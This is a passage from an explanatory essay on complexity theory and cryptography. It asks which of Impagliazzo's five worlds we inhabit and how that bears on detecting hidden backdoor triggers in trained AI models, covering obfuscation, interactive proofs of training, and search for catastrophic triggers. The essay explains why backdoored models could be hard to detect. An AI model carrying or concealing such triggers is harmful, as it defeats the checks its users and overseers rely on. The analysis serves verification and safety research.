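### A proof from the trainer

A trainer could also give a buyer evidence about a model. The buyer does not have to trust the trainer, because in some protocols a false claim almost always fails the buyer's checks.

In 1990, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan showed how a powerful prover can convince a fast verifier of the exact number of inputs on which a circuit outputs 1. Applied to the catastrophe detector C, this could prove that the number is zero, so the model has no triggers, even if the model is obfuscated and no short written proof exists. The verifier writes the count as a sum of a polynomial's values, then checks the sum one variable at a time by asking the prover about random points.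 A prover who lies about the total must keep giving false answers to stay consistent, and is very likely to fail the last check, which the verifier can do alone. But an honest prover must do the counting, which can take around 2ⁿ steps for n-bit inputs, so a trainer with ordinary computers could not do this for most models.

Proving how a model was made is much cheaper. Joe Kilian showed in 1992 how to do this for any efficient computation, assuming a hash function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same hash:

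1. The trainer encodes the record of the training run so that any false step causes errors throughout the encoding.
2. The trainer sends the buyer a short hash that commits them to the whole encoding.
3. The buyer picks a few random places to inspect, and the trainer reveals them along with evidence that they match the hash.

If each inspection catches a false record at least half the time, the chance that 40 inspections all miss it is below one in a trillion. Cryptographic hardness helps the buyer here. In Algorithmica, a trainer could forge the evidence, but the buyer could search for triggers directly.

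With such a proof, a trainer can show that a stated program, dataset and public seed produced the model, without the buyer repeating the training. The trainer can also prove that the model passed particular tests, or that a long safety proof is valid if they have one. The protocol cannot create a safety proof that the trainer lacks, and it cannot prove that a model never deceives its users until someone defines that claim precisely. Even a faithful training run can leave natural triggers that the trainer doesn't know about.

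## Which world are we probably in?

Most cryptographers act as if we live in Cryptomania. Nobody has proved that we do, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP, so the evidence is mainly failed attacks. In late 2026, AI systems found a new attack on one major family of public-key systems and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but neither result rules out any of the five worlds.

### The case for Cryptomania

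When someone opens a secure website, their browser and the site agree on a secret key over a connection that anyone can overhear. Outside Cryptomania, an eavesdropper could feasibly work out the key. Older systems rely on the difficulty of factoring or of a related problem, discrete logarithms. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could solve both quickly. Much of the internet is therefore moving to systems built on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Most web servers and browsers already support one of these systems, ML-KEM, according to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026).

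Lattice systems rely on variants of the learning with errors (LWE) problem. Suppose Alice's secret is the pair 3 and 5, and she works with remainders on division by 17. She picks random multipliers, say 2 and 7, and computes 2 × 3 + 7 × 5 = 41, which leaves remainder 7. She adds a small random error of 1 and publishes the multipliers with the result, 8. A couple of such equations would reveal the secret if they contained no errors, but nobody knows a fast way to recover hundreds of secret numbers from equations that do.

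Oded Regev proved in 2005 that typical LWE puzzles are as hard for quantum computers as the worst cases of certain lattice problems. But those lattice problems are probably not NP-complete, so they could be easy even if P ≠ NP. Nobody has proved a similar result for NP-complete problems.

The evidence for one-way functions is broader than the evidence for public-key cryptography. A hash function only has to scramble its input, and there are many unrelated ways to do that. A public-key system also needs hidden structure that lets the key's owner undo the scrambling, and attackers can sometimes exploit that structure. *Beyond LWE* (2026), a survey of assumptions meant to withstand quantum computers, notes that SIKE, a public-key system being considered for standardisation, was broken with ordinary computers in 2022. Even if every known public-key system were broken, we would still have good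 reason to believe we are in Minicrypt.

### Attacks on lattices in 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by unreleased Claude models, that attacks lattices with extra algebraic structure. ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA use this structure to run faster. For a fixed number of components, the attack takes n^O(log n) steps, where n is the size of each component. That is more than polynomial but far less than exponential.

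In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of 21 cryptographers found that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest standard keys, so older attacks are still better, and even those are impractical. Anthropic found no faster attack for ordinary computers, and none at all on lattices without the extra structure. Some of its other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. The panel expects the attack to improve. Otto notes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026) that the US standards agency has already picked a backup, HQC, built on different mathematics.

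A more serious threat to LWE may rest on a mistaken claim. In August, Simon (2026) claimed a fast solution to a problem whose difficulty LWE depends on, in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem*. Another preprint argues that the algorithm cannot work, and in October *Beyond LWE* still treated such a break as hypothetical.

There may also be unpublished results. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency urged a faster move to new encryption because AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that put existing systems at risk, but it did not name the algorithms (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). The US government also stated that AI poses no immediate threat to cryptography (Kobie, 2026, *Confused by warnings?*).

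On the published evidence, Cryptomania looks about as likely as before if attackers have only ordinary computers, but somewhat less certain if they have quantum computers.

### What obfuscation needs

The theorem against runtime detectors also requires indistinguishability obfuscation, for which the evidence is thinner. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed in 2021 how to build it from four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes:

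- LWE is hard, even when the errors are very small compared with the modulus.
- A similar problem is hard in which most equations are exact, but a small fraction have completely random errors.
- In certain groups built from elliptic curves, no efficient test can tell the disguised product of two disguised numbers from a disguised random number.
- There is a pseudorandom generator in which each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits, and whose output is longer than the seed by a factor of n^τ for some τ > 0.

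The three researchers later removed the need for LWE. Each assumption must hold against attackers who take subexponential time, meaning 2^(n^c) for some small constant c > 0. Shor's algorithm breaks the elliptic-curve assumption, so this construction is not secure against quantum computers. None of the attacks published in late 2026 breaks any of the four assumptions for ordinary computers.

### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

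An instance of 3-SAT is a list of conditions such as "x₁ is true or x₅ is false or x₉ is true", each involving at most three variables. The question is whether some setting of the n variables meets them all. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps, and the best earlier algorithms take about 1.307ⁿ. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which says that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

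OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. For conditions on at most k variables, with k fixed, their algorithms take

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps, multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the formula. They also count the solutions. Simpler proofs soon followed. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes one by Shiva Kintali that gives a separate algorithm for each c, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports an 18-page elementary proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

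The square root comes from how Anthropic's algorithm breaks up the problem, which *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) analyses. Roughly, the algorithm divides the formula among K groups, and every two groups must agree on a shared string of bits. Each level of recursion squares K and reduces the amount each shared bit adds to the exponent of the running time by a factor of about √2. Squaring K doubles its logarithm, so this amount shrinks in proportion to 1/√log K. The extra factor of log log n comes from a first step that splits a formula with many conditions into formulas with fewer.

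This saving grows very slowly with the number of variables. For a trillion variables, log n is about 40, and the new exponent is about 0.84n even if the hidden constant is only 1. The older 1.307ⁿ algorithm has an exponent of 0.39n. With the same constant, the new algorithm would overtake it at around 2⁵⁶⁰ variables.

The real constants are much worse. For formulas with one condition per variable, Majdoddin calculates that Anthropic's algorithm, as published, becomes faster than the best earlier ones at about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ conditions. Majdoddin's improvements lower this to about 2⁴²⁰, but the observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. For general 3-SAT, the estimated crossover is still at 2^(8.6 billion) variables. OpenAI's main algorithm tries every setting unless the formula has more than 2^(10.9 billion) variables. Majdoddin also proves that, with the same reduction from 3-SAT, no algorithm in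 a class that includes Anthropic's can beat the best earlier ones on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, however good its constants.

### Why no world disappears

The five worlds are defined in terms of polynomial time, and the new running time grows faster than any polynomial, and even faster than 2^(n^0.99). So problems in NP could still be hard on average, and one-way functions could still exist. P could also still equal NP.

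The algorithms also don't speed up all of NP. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow points out that they give nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT creates too many variables. The new algorithms are far too slow to yield subexponential algorithms for all of NP this way, which would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps, where the power of n in the exponent shrinks towards zero.

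The same obstacle affects trigger search, because the standard translation of a circuit into 3-SAT uses a variable for every gate. For a model with a trillion gates and a 10,000-bit input, the exponent in the running time after translation would be hundreds of billions, while trying every input takes only 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ runs.

The algorithms do apply directly to one of the assumptions behind obfuscation. In the generator on Jain, Lin and Sahai's list, each output bit depends on a fixed number of seed bits, so finding a seed that gives a certain output is k-SAT with k fixed, and an attacker can do it in slightly subexponential time. This doesn't break the assumption, because the construction only needs the generator to resist attacks that take up to 2^(n^c) steps for some small c, and this attack takes longer.

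### Which verification results lost their support

The refutation of ETH does not affect Sälzer and Lange's proof that network verification is NP-complete, because the proof does not use ETH. It does affect claims about exactly how slow verification must be. Proofs like theirs use a fixed number of ReLUs for each variable and condition, so ETH would have implied that no algorithm could verify every network with k ReLUs in 2^o(k) steps. Trying all 2ᵏ on/off combinations of the ReLUs would then have been close to the best possible method.

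Most of this bound follows from an older conjecture. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to the 1990 Satisfiability Hypothesis, which rules out algorithms taking 2 to the power L^(1−ε) steps on formulas of length L, for any ε > 0. The new algorithms are too slow to contradict it. The paper proves that the hypothesis's bound carries over to any problem to which 3-SAT can be reduced with only a constant-factor increase in size. If the hypothesis holds, the reduction above therefore rules out verification in 2 to the power k^(1−ε) steps.

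Also in 2025, Vincent Froese and colleagues showed that, under ETH, enumerating the linear regions of a two-layer ReLU network with few inputs is an essentially optimal way to check whether its output is ever positive. That claim has lost its support. Their proof that the problem is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs still stands. No algorithm can solve it in time that is exponential only in the number of inputs unless one can find k mutual friends in a large social network in time that is exponential only in k. Adolfi and colleagues' results about subnetworks rely on the same conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1]. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) looks for running-time bounds that follow from it without ETH.

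A faster algorithm does not automatically follow when a lower bound is lost. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gives an algorithm for a graph problem that is faster than ETH had allowed, but it needs a new reduction that keeps the formula small. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) considers problems whose solutions must be connected. The natural way to express that condition takes about n log n variables, which more than cancels the saving.

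### Can anyone eliminate Heuristica?

Ruling out Heuristica requires a proof that if NP is hard in the worst case, it is also hard on average. Shuichi Hirahara has come closest, using a measure of how compressible a string is. The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of x, written Kᵗ(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, where t is a polynomial in the length of x. A string of a million zeros has a very short program. Most strings don't, because there are too few short programs, and fewer than one string in 1,000 can be shortened by more than 10 bits.

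In 2018, Hirahara proved that if NP has errorless heuristics, an efficient algorithm can estimate Kᵗ for every string, with a small error and some slack in the time limit. The argument uses a generator that turns x and a short random seed into a longer string:

1. If x has a short program, so does every output of the generator, because x's program and the seed are enough to reproduce it.
2. An errorless heuristic never certifies a compressible string as incompressible, so it certifies none of these outputs. It does certify most random strings.
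3. If x has no short program, the heuristic must also certify many of the outputs. Otherwise it would distinguish them from random strings, and the generator's design turns any efficient test that does so into a short description of x.
4. Running the heuristic on many outputs therefore gives an estimate of how compressible x is.

If estimating Kᵗ this roughly were NP-hard, errorless Heuristica could not exist, but nobody has proved that it is NP-hard. In 2022, Hirahara proved that it is NP-hard to find the smallest circuit that fits a partly specified table of outputs. That problem is related, but the 2018 argument does not cover partly specified tables.

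UP is the class of NP problems in which every yes answer has exactly one proof. In 2021, Hirahara showed that if some UP problem cannot be solved in 2^O(n/log n) steps on n-bit inputs in the worst case, then some NP problem has no algorithm that is fast on average. Assuming only that some NP problem is this hard, Hirahara showed only that some NP problem has no algorithm that is fast on average and whose running time on each instance is easy to estimate in advance.

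The refutation of ETH does not rule out either assumption, and 3-SAT was never evidence for them. A formula with v variables takes at least about v log v bits to write, because each variable's name takes about log v bits. An n-bit formula therefore has at most about n/log n variables, so trying every setting takes only 2^O(n/log n) steps. The evidence comes from other problems, such as inverting a one-to-one function that scrambles n bits. Such a function's circuit has at least about n gates, so the new algorithms still need more than 2^O(n/log n) steps to invert it.

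The new algorithms do contradict the premise of one related theorem. Lijie Chen, Hirahara and Neekon Vafa assumed ETH to show that some problems whose solutions can be checked in linear time have no nearly linear-time algorithm on average, again counting only algorithms whose running time is easy to estimate. Their other results assume that some problems in UP or similar classes need more than about 2^√n steps, which the new algorithms do not contradict.

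### From compression to one-way functions

Eliminating Pessiland requires deriving one-way functions from average-case hardness. In 2020, Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass showed that one-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is mildly hard on average, meaning that for some polynomial p, no efficient algorithm computes Kᵗ correctly on more than a fraction 1 − 1/p(n) of n-bit strings. It would therefore be enough to prove that average-case hardness implies that Kᵗ is mildly hard.

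One direction of the proof uses a function that takes a length ℓ and a program of ℓ bits, runs the program for t steps, and outputs ℓ and whatever the program printed. An inverter for this function finds the shortest program for a string x by trying every ℓ in turn.

An inverter may fail on some outputs, so Liu and Pass also had to show that it works on most random strings. Suppose strings have 1,000 bits, and every string has a program of at most 1,010 bits. The function outputs each string, along with the length of its shortest program, with probability at least 2⁻¹⁰¹⁰/1,010. Choosing a string uniformly at random gives each one probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is at most about a million times as large. An inverter that fails on one in a billion of the function's outputs therefore fails on at most about one random string in a thousand.

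For the other direction, a one-way function gives a pseudorandom generator whose outputs have shorter programs than typical random strings. An algorithm that computed Kᵗ on enough strings would distinguish those outputs from random strings.

A year later, Liu and Pass studied a variant of this problem, due to Leonid Levin, that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length instead of fixing a time limit. They found that the variant is hard for error-prone heuristics exactly when one-way functions exist, at least at infinitely many input lengths, and hard for errorless heuristics exactly when EXP ≠ BPP, meaning that fast randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem solvable in exponential time. Almost all theorists believe that EXP ≠ BPP. If someone could turn error-prone heuristics for this problem into errorless ones, proving EXP ≠ BPP would rule out every world except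 Minicrypt and Cryptomania, apart from the caveat about input lengths.

Hirahara showed in 2023 that one-way functions exist if and only if NP is hard in the worst case and it is NP-hard to approximate a generalised form of Kᵗ, which measures how briefly one can describe a string given typical samples of related information. Proving the second condition would be another way to rule out both Heuristica and Pessiland.

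### What the oracles rule out

Each of the five worlds exists relative to some oracle. Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay gave an oracle for Algorithmica in 1975, Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich gave one for Minicrypt in 1989, Hoeteck Wee gave one for Pessiland in 2006, and Impagliazzo gave one for Heuristica in 2011. An oracle that directly supplies public-key encryption gives Cryptomania. Ruling out any of these worlds therefore requires a proof that stops working when programs can consult an oracle.

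Hirahara's 2021 theorem holds relative to every oracle, and methods that share this property can improve it only so far. Hirahara and Nanashima constructed an oracle that makes the entire polynomial hierarchy easy on average while some UP problem still takes almost 2^(n/log n) steps. A proof from a substantially weaker assumption would have to fail relative to that oracle.

Another barrier applies to reductions that treat an average-case solver as a black box and fix all their queries in advance. Bogdanov and Trevisan showed that such a reduction from an NP-complete problem would collapse the polynomial hierarchy. Hirahara's 2018 argument avoids this barrier because the heuristic's code becomes part of the short description of x. The missing proof of NP-hardness would have to use a technique that does not work relative to every oracle, and such techniques exist.

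AI systems may find a proof that rules out some of the five worlds. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Roughly, this means that no small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent. The result rules out none of the five worlds, because an ordinary algorithm can also work with the bits of the numbers. *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (Parekh, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson as expecting that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". Such a proof would rule out Algorithmica, except for the version with fast randomised algorithms, but not Heuristica or Pessiland.

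### A world has no size, but a model does

We could know which world we are in and still not know how hard it is to check a particular model, because the definitions only concern how the work grows as the inputs get longer. If a particular model has a trigger, some short program prints it, even if nobody knows which one. To judge the difficulty at a fixed size, one has to estimate how much computation the best known attack needs.

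The lattice attack shows that growth rates can be misleading. In ML-KEM, n is 256, so n^(log n) is only 2⁶⁴, and the data centre imagined earlier could perform that many operations in a fifth of a second. But the attack needs more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, because the growth rate leaves out constants in the exponent. The attack also gains its advantage as n increases, whereas CIRG notes that ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by adding components and keeping n at 256.

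Conversely, a cryptographic scheme can be broken without changing which world we are in. The signature scheme Rainbow relied on the difficulty of solving systems of quadratic equations, which is NP-hard in general. *Beyond LWE* recounts that in 2022 Ward Beullens recovered keys at Rainbow's lowest security level in an average of 53 hours on a laptop.

Cryptographers publish estimates of how many operations the best attack needs for each standard key size. Nobody seems to have comparable estimates for finding a natural trigger in a trained network with a given number of weights.
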